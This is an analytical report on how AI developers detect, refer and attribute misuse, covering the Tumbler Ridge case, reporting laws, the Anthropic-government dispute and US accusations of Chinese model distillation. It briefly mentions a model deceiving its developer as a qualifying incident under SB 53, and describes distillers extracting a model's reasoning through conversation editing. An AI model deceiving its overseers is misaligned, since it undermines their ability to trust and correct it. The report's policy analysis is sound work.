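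The account of an argument among the staff comes from press reports. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, says some employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert the police. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson, says roughly a dozen employees reviewed the case and the leadership overruled those who wanted to call the police. Edelson is campaigning on the case, so it has an interest in presenting the most damaging version.

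American law did not require OpenAI to set its threshold so high. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress allowed emergency disclosures only where the danger was "immediate", but it removed that word the following year. But the exception, as worded, covers only American agencies, so the safest way to share the conversations themselves would have been through the FBI. O'Leary mentioned neither point in the letter and explained the decision by the company's own threshold.

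OpenAI has since changed its evidence requirements more than its threshold for referral. *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) still requires "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but reviewers can now find such a risk even if the user has not mentioned a target, a means or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account under these criteria.

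In her letter, written 16 days after the attack, she said OpenAI had begun revising its criteria with outside experts "several months" before she wrote it. If the new criteria were in use before February, reviewing accounts banned under the old ones might have led to a referral in time. OpenAI did not agree to such a review until March.

The attacker had also opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but found this account only after the police had made her name public. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a media report that she discussed weapons and violent fantasies with ChatGPT in the months before the shooting. If the report's timing is right, the most urgent warning signs came after the ban. Banning her without a referral may then have made matters worse, because she knew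 she was being watched but nobody who could help had been alerted.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, claiming that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police force, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Diab, in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, gives reasons to doubt this claim. Officers had gone to the home on several mental health calls, and doctors had admitted the attacker to hospital against her will more than once. The police had also seized guns from the household, then returned them when their lawful owner petitioned.

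Diab, a law professor, takes this to show that people close to her knew much more than OpenAI did. But the same facts could support the province's position, because officers who knew about the hospital stays and the guns were better able than OpenAI to recognise what the conversations meant. A call would have been worth making, though nobody can show that it would have prevented the attack.

### Missed warnings and unnecessary visits

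OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI did not break down the total by country or type of threat, or say how often the police found a real danger. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI also gave no earlier figure for comparison. However, in the six months from July to December 2025, OpenAI handed over text in response to only 62 ordinary requests. It may now give police more conversations by its own decision than in response to warrants.

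A lower threshold catches more attackers, but finding each extra one requires more visits to innocent people. In an invented example, a strict threshold produces 200 referrals, ten of which concern someone who would otherwise have attacked. A looser one produces 2,000 referrals and catches 14 attackers. The looser threshold finds one attacker in every 143 referrals overall, but the 1,800 additional referrals find only four more attackers, or one in 450.

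Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on what the police do. Most people would probably accept 450 calm conversations with a trained officer to prevent one school shooting, but far fewer would accept 450 armed raids. OpenAI has argued that frequent referrals could distress young people when officers arrive unannounced. In some countries such a visit means much worse than distress, so a developer with users worldwide needs to know how a police force behaves before sending it someone's name.

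Diab argues against a legal duty to report. Banks and doctors must report some suspicions, but a bank can see the suspicious transaction itself, while an AI company must predict what someone will do from fragments of language. Those fragments may come from someone who is venting or writing a crime novel. A company that risked a penalty for silence would report every doubtful case, and users who feared the police would stop confiding in the chatbot, so the warnings would disappear too. Diab prefers voluntary standards that companies work out with the police and health professionals.

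*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), published by a law journal at the University of Minnesota, argues for a legal duty to report clear threats, with an independent body of experts deciding borderline cases. It concedes that such a law might not have settled the Tumbler Ridge case. Diab replies to similar proposals that a panel would still depend on companies scanning everyone's conversations, and would know no more about the person's life than the companies do.

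That objection is right about the scanning, but the companies already do it. A panel could also see more than fragments if the law let it ask the police whether they knew the person. It could then have considered the June conversations together with the hospital admissions and the seized guns, without first sending an officer to the house. Its access to police records would need strict limits, because otherwise someone could face a background check for writing a violent short story.

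### What Canada proposes to require

Canada has no clear law that makes AI companies report dangerous users. Two weeks after the shooting, ministers met OpenAI's executives and complained that the company had brought no substantial new safety measures, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI then promised a direct contact for the Canadian police. In June the government introduced Bill C-34, which would regulate social media and chatbots.

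Canada's Bill C-34 would require companies to disclose how they refer cases to the police, but it would not specify when they must do so. McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's guide, says a company would have to describe any protocol for alerting the police to a risk of death or serious injury, and disclose how often it alerts them. A new regulator could impose penalties of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and the maximum fine for a prosecuted offence would be 20 million dollars or 5%. The regulator could also publish guidance on when companies should contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*.

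An opinion article, The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, warns that the bill would lead companies to report too much. It also notes that the bill requires a company's criteria only "if any exist", so a company with no protocol might comply by saying it has none. Disclosure would at least provide the figures that OpenAI left out. It would be more useful if companies also had to publish how many referrals led to help, an arrest or nothing.

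A stricter law might not have changed the decision in June 2025. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, thought a legal minimum would probably not differ much from OpenAI's policy at the time, according to the Lethbridge Herald (2026).

A legal duty for companies to scan for violent intent would create another problem, because defendants could argue that the scanning was the government's own search. American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find but not to search for it, which helps courts treat the searches as private. Canada's constitution also protects against unreasonable searches, and Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists this protection among the rights the bill may affect.

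The bill was still in committee on 5 December, with amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general has asked the federal government to make AI companies accountable under criminal law (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). The province's independent privacy commissioner is also investigating, and OpenAI has gone to court to resist an order for documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). OpenAI may have good legal grounds, but its resistance makes it harder for outsiders to check its account of the case.

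### Warning the victims

Victims of hacking need to be warned quickly. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate took about 34 hours to copy more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems. These tokens let an intruder into an account without a password, and each company could have cancelled its own if it had known. If a developer waits to tell victims until its public report months later, most will already have lost their data.

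The law is less of an obstacle to warning victims than to telling the police. A developer can tell a hospital that an intruder is using a particular administrator's account, and give it the addresses involved, without quoting the intruder's conversations. If the developer does need to reveal some text, and the intruder was also abusing its service, the exception for protecting its own property may help.

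Reaching the right person is harder. GTG-20006, the espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia, copied whole mailboxes from drone manufacturers, so the intruders might have read a warning sent by email. Victims also have reason to distrust a stranger's message about a security problem, because it looks like a common trick. One ShinyHunters suspect claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the same attacker had broken into and extorted. A developer should therefore telephone the victim on a number it finds independently, or go through the national cybersecurity agency.

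Some attacks have too many victims for the developer to warn each one directly. One intrusion through a software supplier exposed data from thousands of its customers, and only the supplier has the full list. The developer has to rely on the supplier to pass the warning on, even though the supplier is embarrassed and perhaps negotiating with extortionists. The developer should give the supplier a short deadline and tell the authorities if the customers aren't warned by then.

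People under surveillance are the hardest to warn. An official's prompts may name a dissident and describe their habits but give no safe way to reach them, and a message to a phone the state monitors could put them in more danger. Human rights organisations that already know the person can sometimes help, but the developer then has to give a third party the name of someone at risk. It should first ask whether the organisation can reach people in that community, and name the person only if it can.

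### Sharing between developers

OpenAI has found that threat actors often use several companies' models, so one company's ban may only send them to another. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. Companies also pass on tips directly, as when OpenAI alerted Anthropic in the Kenyan case.

Companies can most easily share the traces of an attack and descriptions of behaviour. If Anthropic tells Google that a group rebuilds its malware whenever security software detects it, Google can look for the same pattern without learning anyone's name. Sharing the names of suspects is riskier. If one company wrongly bans a virologist and the others copy the ban, she loses access to every leading model, and an appeal to the first company would not restore her other accounts. A company that receives a name should therefore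 treat it as a tip and ban the user only for what it finds in its own records.

Competition law is another reason for care, because competitors that jointly refuse to serve a customer may be organising an illegal boycott. Some of the accounts they most want to close belong to Chinese rivals. The 2015 act protects companies from antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats, but it is doubtful that this covers information about distillation by paying customers.

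Sharing also affects what readers should conclude from the reports. If OpenAI sends Anthropic a tip and both then accuse the same actor, readers may think the two companies identified that actor independently. Each company should say where its investigation started and which evidence it found itself.

### Duties to report incidents

Two newer sets of rules require frontier developers to tell a regulator about serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours.

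SB 53 covers very little ordinary misuse. An incident qualifies if someone is hurt because a developer lost control of a model or an intruder obtained it, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that greatly increases the danger. Otherwise it must involve harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single event. The Tumbler Ridge attack killed eight people and injured about 25, too few to meet that threshold. GTG-1002's handful of break-ins would almost certainly not have qualified either.

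The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for the initial report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
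| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The European threshold is much lower, because one death can be enough. If the shooting had happened in France, OpenAI would have had to consider within ten days whether ChatGPT had contributed to it, but that duty would have begun only after someone had died. Neither set of rules would have required OpenAI to act in June 2025, when it had a worrying account but there was no victim yet.

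### Answering to a government that is also a customer

The American government buys AI models, regulates the companies that make them, gives those companies tips and receives their findings. In 2026 it also tried to punish one of the companies, Anthropic. *Non-State Entities and National Security* (Kris, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had prohibited the use of Claude for "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons". In late February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, raised the possibility of invoking a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security. Three days later he instead declared it a supply chain risk, and President Trump told agencies to stop using its products.

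Anthropic sued, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for it on its central claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and had broken the rules for administrative decisions. She cancelled the designation, the order to agencies and a ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three measures it was meant to support. In the memo, its author complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later, he or she emailed the company about a contract, saying the two sides were "very close".

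The victory was incomplete because a second designation, under a different law, was still before an appeals court in Washington at the end of August. Lin's ruling also left agencies free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

The dispute is evidence both for and against the independence of Anthropic's threat intelligence from the American government. Anthropic resisted the government in public and won, and in September it accused officials of the United Arab Emirates, an American partner, of running an influence operation. But it also kept working with the government during the lawsuit and briefed several agencies on its Mythos model. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI named an American actor in its 2026 reports, so outsiders have not seen how either would handle evidence against an American agency.

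The ruling would help a company that lost its contracts in retaliation for publishing such evidence, but not one whose contract an agency let expire without giving a reason. If a company drops an investigation to avoid trouble, a court has nothing to review. The more a company depends on government business, the easier it also is for a defendant to argue that the company searched their conversations on the government's behalf.

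Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, warns that technology companies now make national security decisions although voters cannot remove them, and that governments that bring these companies under control also gain power over private life. He proposes, among other remedies, publishing informal deals between governments and companies more widely and strengthening legal protection against official coercion.

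Developers could apply the first of these to their own reports without waiting for a law. Each report could state whether an agency had requested the investigation, seen a draft, or asked for a change or a delay. A developer could also decide on and publish a rule now for cases such as an American police department using its model to compile files on protesters. If it waited for a real case, it would have to choose the rule while the department, or the federal government, was threatening to cancel a contract.

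## What follows when a company accuses a foreign state or its firms

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published joint advisory AA26-251A, which accused six Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation the next day and threatened countermeasures. The dispute had begun less than seven months earlier, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic complained that their models were being copied. Since then, official backing for the accusation had grown far more than the public evidence for it.

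### From company posts to a diplomatic protest

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal departments a memorandum, NSTM-4. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) quotes its main claim, that entities "principally based in China" were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to distil American models. Kratsios promised that the administration would tell AI companies what it knew, help them coordinate their defences, work with them on best practices, and "explore a range of measures" to hold the culprits accountable. The Next Web noted that the memo was a policy statement rather than a binding rule and came with no sanctions.

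Kratsios wrote that the government had information about these campaigns, but he didn't publish it. The "tens of thousands" of accounts he cited fits the 24,000 that Anthropic had reported in February, so he may have been using Anthropic's figure.

The next day the State Department sent a cable to American diplomats worldwide, telling them to raise the matter with their host governments. GMA News' *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*, a Reuters story, reports that the cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic had named the same three companies two months before. The department also sent Beijing a demarche, a formal diplomatic protest. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander".

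The cable was meant partly to warn foreigners about using distilled models, which it described as cheap products that do not match the full performance of the originals. Five months later the NSA warned that distillation lets Chinese models "continually close the technology gap", according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. Both claims could be partly true if the copies do well on some tasks and badly on others. But a diplomat who tells a foreign ministry that Chinese models are inferior also helps American companies sell theirs.

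On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to determine which companies had carried out such attacks, and would create a public list of them. Officials would then vote on whether to add those companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations on it. The president could also freeze the companies' assets.

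Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* says the bill's assessment is valuable because the debate had until then relied on "corporate disclosures by the targeted labs". However, the bill directs officials to consult the targeted companies. If officials collected no other evidence, the government's assessment would repeat the same disclosures.

The administration was more willing to accuse China than to act against it. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that President Trump was about to visit Beijing to seek economic concessions. Uren suspected that this was why Kratsios had left chip exports out of the memo. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the White House similarly held back from putting DeepSeek on the Entity List to avoid raising tensions,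 although the proposed grounds were the company's alleged military ties, not distillation.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July. Six days later Kratsios accused the company of using Claude Fable 5 to help build it, and American officials threatened an investigation and sanctions. Researchers doubted the claim because Fable had been publicly available for only about 15 days.

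Their objection works well against the strongest version of the claim. Developers spend months on the main training of a large model, using an enormous quantity of text, and Fable cannot have contributed to most of that. They then do shorter rounds of training on examples of good answers, where a few million examples can make a difference. By Anthropic's count, Moonshot averaged about 250,000 exchanges a day with Claude between May and July. At that rate it could have collected 2.5 million exchanges in ten days and kept five days for training, testing and release. That schedule would have been very hurried, and the estimate assumes that all the traffic went to Fable. Fable may have improved Kimi K3 a little, but it probably doesn't explain why the model is good.

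China's commerce ministry made a version of the same argument in the statement that CSET translated, complaining that Washington had ignored the "extremely short interval" between American and Chinese releases. A short interval does leave less time for copying, but it is also what one would expect if a company had its accounts and software ready and started copying on the day of a release. The release dates alone therefore cannot establish whether copying occurred.

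Anthropic's September report gave little support to the claim about Kimi K3, since it named only Zhipu as having tried to distil Fable. The agencies still repeated the claim in their advisory that month. Anthropic may have given them unpublished evidence, they may have had their own, or they may have relied on what Kratsios had said in July. The dates of Moonshot's first request to Fable and of Kimi K3's last round of training would do much to settle whether the claim is true, but neither appears to be public.

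### Whether the advisory confirms the companies' claims

The advisory is much more detailed than the April memo. It lists the American models that each company targeted, including 18 for Moonshot, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Comparing the companies accused in each document can show where the information came from.

| Company | Anthropic, February | State Department cable, April | Joint advisory, September | Anthropic, September |
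|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moonshot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MiniMax | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| StepFun | No | No | Yes | No |
| SenseTime | No | No | No | Yes |
| Xiaomi | No | No | No | Yes |

The agencies had information beyond Anthropic's two reports. They accused StepFun, which neither report had done, and listed Gemini models among DeepSeek's targets, although Google had not publicly named a culprit in February. The additional information may have come from American intelligence or from what Google, OpenAI and xAI told the agencies privately.

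Some of the advisory seems to come from the companies. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) mentions the advisory's use of industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts. The agencies also wrote, as Anthropic had in February, that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Press accounts of the advisory mention no intercepted messages, seized servers or payment records.

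The agencies may secretly have such evidence, but readers should not assume that they do. Suppose a reader thinks, based on Anthropic's evidence, that the odds are 4 to 1 that DeepSeek ran a distillation campaign. If the NSA had reached the same conclusion from its own sources, and was five times as likely to do so if the accusation was true than if it was false, the odds would rise to 20 to 1, or about 95%. If all the agencies were relying only on Anthropic's data, the odds would stay at 4 to 1, or 80%, however many of them signed. Without revealing any secrets, the agencies could have helped readers choose between these figures by marking each claim as their own observation, a company's report, or information from a public document.

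The claims about DeepSeek also have a problem with dates. According to SecureWorld, the agencies wrote that DeepSeek's campaign had helped train its V3 and R1 models, and that the campaign's targets included Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025 and the other two later that year, so these models could have helped only with updated versions of V3 and R1.

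The agencies also called the $5.6 million training cost that DeepSeek published for V3 in December 2024 "misleading", because it left out the cost of the data DeepSeek had obtained by distillation. Of the models that SecureWorld lists as DeepSeek's targets, only some variants of GPT-4 existed by then, so the agencies' criticism depends on those variants. DeepSeek had said that the figure excluded its earlier research and experiments, so people who quoted it as the full cost of the model were wrong, whether or not DeepSeek copied anything.

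The agencies advised developers to secretly give slightly worse answers to accounts they suspect of distillation, which could harm people who have nothing to do with China. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) objected that every false alarm would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to know. A customer banned by mistake can at least appeal. The agencies wanted developers to tell legitimate safety researchers about such changes, but a developer that could reliably distinguish researchers from distillers would not give researchers worse answers by mistake.

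### When a state is responsible for a company's conduct

The agencies wrote that the campaigns had gone on "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the advisory that the state had directed or coordinated them. CyberScoop put the agencies' judgement more strongly, describing a practice that Beijing "tacitly encouraged". Awareness is easy to claim for the later part of the period, because the State Department had protested to the Chinese government, which therefore knew about the accusations by April at the latest.

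In international law, the difference between knowing about an act, encouraging it and directing it can decide whether a state is responsible for it. The UN's International Law Commission set out the main rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility.

| What the evidence shows | Is the state responsible for the act? |
|---|---|
| A government body did it | Yes, even if the officials exceeded their orders |
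| A private actor did it on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | Yes |
| A private actor did it, and the state later adopted the act as its own | Yes |
| The state knew about it and did nothing | Not for the act itself, but perhaps for failing to prevent harm to another state |
| It served the state's aims | No |

The International Court of Justice requires a high degree of control before it holds a state responsible for the acts of a group it supports. In 1986 the court found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not hold it responsible for their abuses, because nobody had shown that it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. A tribunal for the wars in the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test in 1999, but the court kept its own in 2007. By the court's standard, China would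 be responsible for distillation if a ministry ordered Alibaba to copy Claude, but not if the state only subsidized Alibaba or an official praised its models in a speech.

Many of the attributions in the companies' reports do not meet this standard. A case described only as "state-aligned" belongs in the last row of the table. Anthropic judged that one actor was a contractor with clients "likely" connected to Chinese state security. That case might belong in the second row, but only if the client ordered the operation and did not just buy the result.

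A state must also have broken an international obligation. Breaking Anthropic's terms of service does not count, and international law does not generally forbid spying in peacetime. The closest thing to a rule on distillation is a 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer for commercial advantage. That commitment was political, not legal, and it is unclear whether a model's answers count as intellectual property. Even if they do, a government that knows about distillation is not necessarily supporting it.

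These rules still allow the United States to punish the companies. A state may usually decide what to export and to whom, within its trade agreements, so the United States can put Moonshot on the Entity List without proving that Beijing was involved. It would need to prove state responsibility to take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that a state may take in response to another state's wrongdoing. If it took them against the wrong state, it would be breaking the law itself.

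### The UN norm on substantiating accusations

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed that accusations against states of organising and carrying out wrongful acts "should be substantiated". The group added that tracing an activity to a country's territory or equipment may not be enough to attribute it to that country's government. A later group repeated both points in 2021.

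The norm is not binding, and the experts did not say how much evidence an accuser should give, or to whom. In the American view, a government should have good evidence, but international law does not oblige it to reveal that evidence before it acts, as the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, said in 2016.

The norm applies to governments, so Anthropic did not violate it in November 2025 when it accused a Chinese state-sponsored group without giving its reasons. But a government that repeats a company's accusation against another state takes on the duty to substantiate it, which it cannot do if the company has not shown it the evidence. In the 2026 advisory, the agencies had little to substantiate about the Chinese state because they accused six companies of distillation and said only that the state probably knew about it.

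### How the accused governments replied

China's commerce ministry said on 9 September that the accusations had "neither a factual nor a legal basis" (translated by the newsletter Sinocism, 2026). Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* observed that the foreign ministry had addressed none of the claims about particular companies, nor the account of how they had disguised their requests.

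The commerce ministry accused the Americans of tying the interests of "certain companies and capital" to national security. The Americans should take this argument seriously, because the original accusations did start with companies that compete with the accused. A government that had published its own evidence would have had a better answer. The ministry also called the companies' geographic restrictions unfair terms. This seems a weak excuse for fake accounts, since a company is normally free not to sell its services in a country.

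The ministry also accused the United States of double standards, because American companies distil Chinese models too. But China's leading developers publish many of their models for others to use, so an American company usually has permission to distil them, or at least does not need a false identity to do so. The comparison would be fairer if the ministry had named an American company that broke a Chinese developer's terms.

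China threatened countermeasures only if the United States acted to "contain and suppress" Chinese AI companies under the pretext of fighting distillation, and was otherwise willing to discuss AI. Beijing was therefore prepared to tolerate an advisory but not sanctions. It also took Anthropic's account of the data leaks seriously enough to investigate DeepSeek and Moonshot.

When Anthropic blamed Chinese state hackers in November 2025, China's foreign ministry objected to "accusations made without evidence". That was a fair objection to the published report. It was less fair in 2026, when the American agencies listed companies, models and methods that the accused could have disputed one by one. Governments reject accusations in much the same words whether the evidence is good or bad, so a denial is very weak evidence of who is right.

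Neither the United Arab Emirates nor Mali appears to have replied publicly to the findings in Anthropic's September report about the Emirati influence operation and the Malian surveillance system. One reason may be that few foreign reporters can question officials in Bamako at regular briefings, as they can a Chinese spokesperson. The Malian case also has no obvious foreign victim, so a complaint would probably come under human rights treaties, which protect people from their own government, rather than as one state's claim against another.

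The US government does not appear to have taken up either case, although Anthropic had high confidence in the Emirati attribution. The accusations that led to a memo, a cable and an advisory were against Chinese competitors of American companies. The attention a government gives an accusation is therefore a poor guide to how well the company has proved it.

### Talks and restrictions since September

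The U.S. and Chinese governments kept talking. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that on 26 September they agreed to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported that they would also set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quoted plans to use the dialogue to share methods of testing AI models.

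Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). They do not appear to have settled anything about distillation.

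According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the United States had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. AI developers took more action themselves. Anthropic, for instance, stopped users from editing a conversation's history, a technique that had helped distillers extract Claude's reasoning.

The government's strongest measure was a Commerce Department rule that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen summit. It requires licences before Chinese companies can use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quoted analysts who thought the rule would test the détente. China had threatened to respond to action taken in the name of fighting distillation. But the rule restricts Chinese companies whether or not anyone has accused them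 of copying, so it is not a penalty for distillation.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) has some of the best evidence so far about how much Chinese companies depend on copying. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but did not. Someone familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. If so, Z.AI had been relying on American models' answers, which counting exchanges cannot show. The source was anonymous, though, and a company behind schedule may prefer to blame American obstruction. On 23 November Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models about three times the size.

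The same article reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its computing power abroad. This suggests that chips matter a great deal to Moonshot, but it doesn't show how much Claude matters to the company.

### What governments gain and lose from private attribution

In *Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Incidents* (2021), Sasha Romanosky and Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, an American research organisation, examined how companies' accusations against foreign states and their firms affect governments. They wrote about security firms, but much of their analysis also applies to AI developers.

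A government can benefit by citing a company's findings without exposing its own secrets. If the NSA knows about a campaign because it has broken into a Chinese company's network, it cannot say so without losing that access. It can instead make the accusation publicly by pointing to Anthropic's February post.

Outsiders can't tell from a public document that cites the company whether the government has excellent secret evidence or none. An ally deciding whether to stop using DeepSeek should ask the US government, through confidential channels if necessary, what it knows beyond what the companies told it. A close intelligence partner may get an answer, but a private company choosing between Claude and Kimi almost certainly won't.

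Private attribution can also pressure a government to respond before it wants to. Once a company has publicly blamed a foreign state, reporters and legislators ask what the government will do, even if it would have preferred to wait, keep watching the hackers or raise the matter quietly. In 2026 the companies made their disclosures in February, and by late April the administration had to manage the dispute in the weeks before an important summit. It accused China in public but postponed the penalties, so the disclosures may have forced only a public statement. The administration also had its own reasons to speak and may have needed little pressure.

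A developer can reduce this risk by telling the government before publishing, but it should not let officials control the timing or the conclusion. A few days' notice lets diplomats prepare an answer and an intelligence agency protect an operation. Months of notice would let the government delay an accusation until it was useful in a negotiation.

The government can also put a company in a difficult position. When Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Fable, Anthropic was fighting the administration in court while asking it for help against distillation, so it had little to gain from correcting a White House official who was on its side. But Anthropic had records of who used Fable and when. If those records did not support his claim, Anthropic should have said so, because most people would assume that an accusation about its model came from the company.

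## Having the findings checked by outsiders

Anthropic's investigation in the Central African Republic apparently began with two invoices of about €20 each, for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions from April and May 2026. All Eyes on Wagner, which tracks Russian influence operations, obtained the invoices, traced the email addresses on them to one man, and passed the information to OpenAI and Anthropic (All Eyes on Wagner, 2026). It had already named him in a May 2026 article as the local media manager of Politology, formerly the Wagner Group's influence branch (All Eyes on Wagner, 2026).

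OpenAI matched the subscriptions to a group of ChatGPT accounts, which confirmed that the invoices belonged to real customers, and suspended the accounts. Their users had mainly translated and summarised press coverage of the country. The other details on the invoices did little to identify anyone. The billing address was a building of holiday flats in Madrid, and one invoice named a man who had worked at the French embassy in Bangui and whom media tied to Politology had attacked.

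Anthropic wrote that the researchers had "independently confirmed the identities" of the people involved. "Independently" overstates it, since Anthropic had the researchers' tip before it looked. But the contents of the Claude account did test the identification. The account held employment contracts and staff appraisals for Radio Lengo Songo, as one would expect from Politology's media manager. It could have held only work for private clients, since the man had run a translation business in Paris until the end of 2025.

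The outside evidence that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, controls Politology is narrower than the number of articles suggests. All Eyes on Wagner relied on about 1,400 leaked pages that The Continent, a pan-African newspaper, had obtained and shared with other media. Forbidden Stories and IStories' *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026) appear to have used the same leak. Forbidden Stories found that the leaked papers treated the radio station as a key player. IStories quotes a draft strategy that promised "assistance from the SVR", for example in placing agents of influence in the leadership of the UN mission. All Eyes on Wagner goes further and describes operational and financial control. Anthropic repeated the claim of control without adding evidence, so its report should not count as another confirmation.

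### Tips, matches and tests

OpenAI's tip about Kenya confirmed much less. OpenAI told Anthropic about "recidivist activity", meaning that someone it had dealt with before was back. Anthropic then searched its own records and found a user who wrote political tweets in batches of exactly 50 and promoted shops in the same way. Anthropic did not say whether this was the person OpenAI had in mind, or whether OpenAI agreed with its conclusions. It concluded only that the campaign was local and "plausibly" aligned with the ruling coalition, and it could not name the organisers.

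A tip is more useful to readers if the source has also published it. In OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024), the first lead came from a report by researchers at Clemson University, so anyone could compare the two accounts. Only OpenAI and Anthropic can compare OpenAI's Kenyan tip with what Anthropic concluded from it.

The outside work on S2T, the Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor, was three years old. *When your “friends” spy on you* (Rueckert, 2023) described a 93-page sales brochure that Forbidden Stories had found among more than 500,000 leaked Colombian military documents. The reporters linked the brochure to S2T by matching its graphics and technical terms with those on the company's website. A Colombian firm confirmed an agreement to distribute S2T's products, and a former employee said S2T had long pitched methods like those in the brochure. S2T did not respond to the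 reporters.

Anthropic wrote that its findings "independently corroborate" this investigation. They support the reporters' account of what S2T sells, because a brochure may promise things a company cannot build, and Anthropic saw engineers building some of what S2T's brochure promised. But it saw only a pilot that sorted social media users and prepared fake accounts, and it could not confirm the later stages in the brochure, such as phishing and taking over phones.

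The match is weaker evidence that the user was S2T. Other vendors sell similar tools, and anyone could have read about the brochure since 2023. Anthropic did not explain how it connected the account to the company. If it relied on the resemblance to the brochure, that resemblance cannot also confirm the connection.

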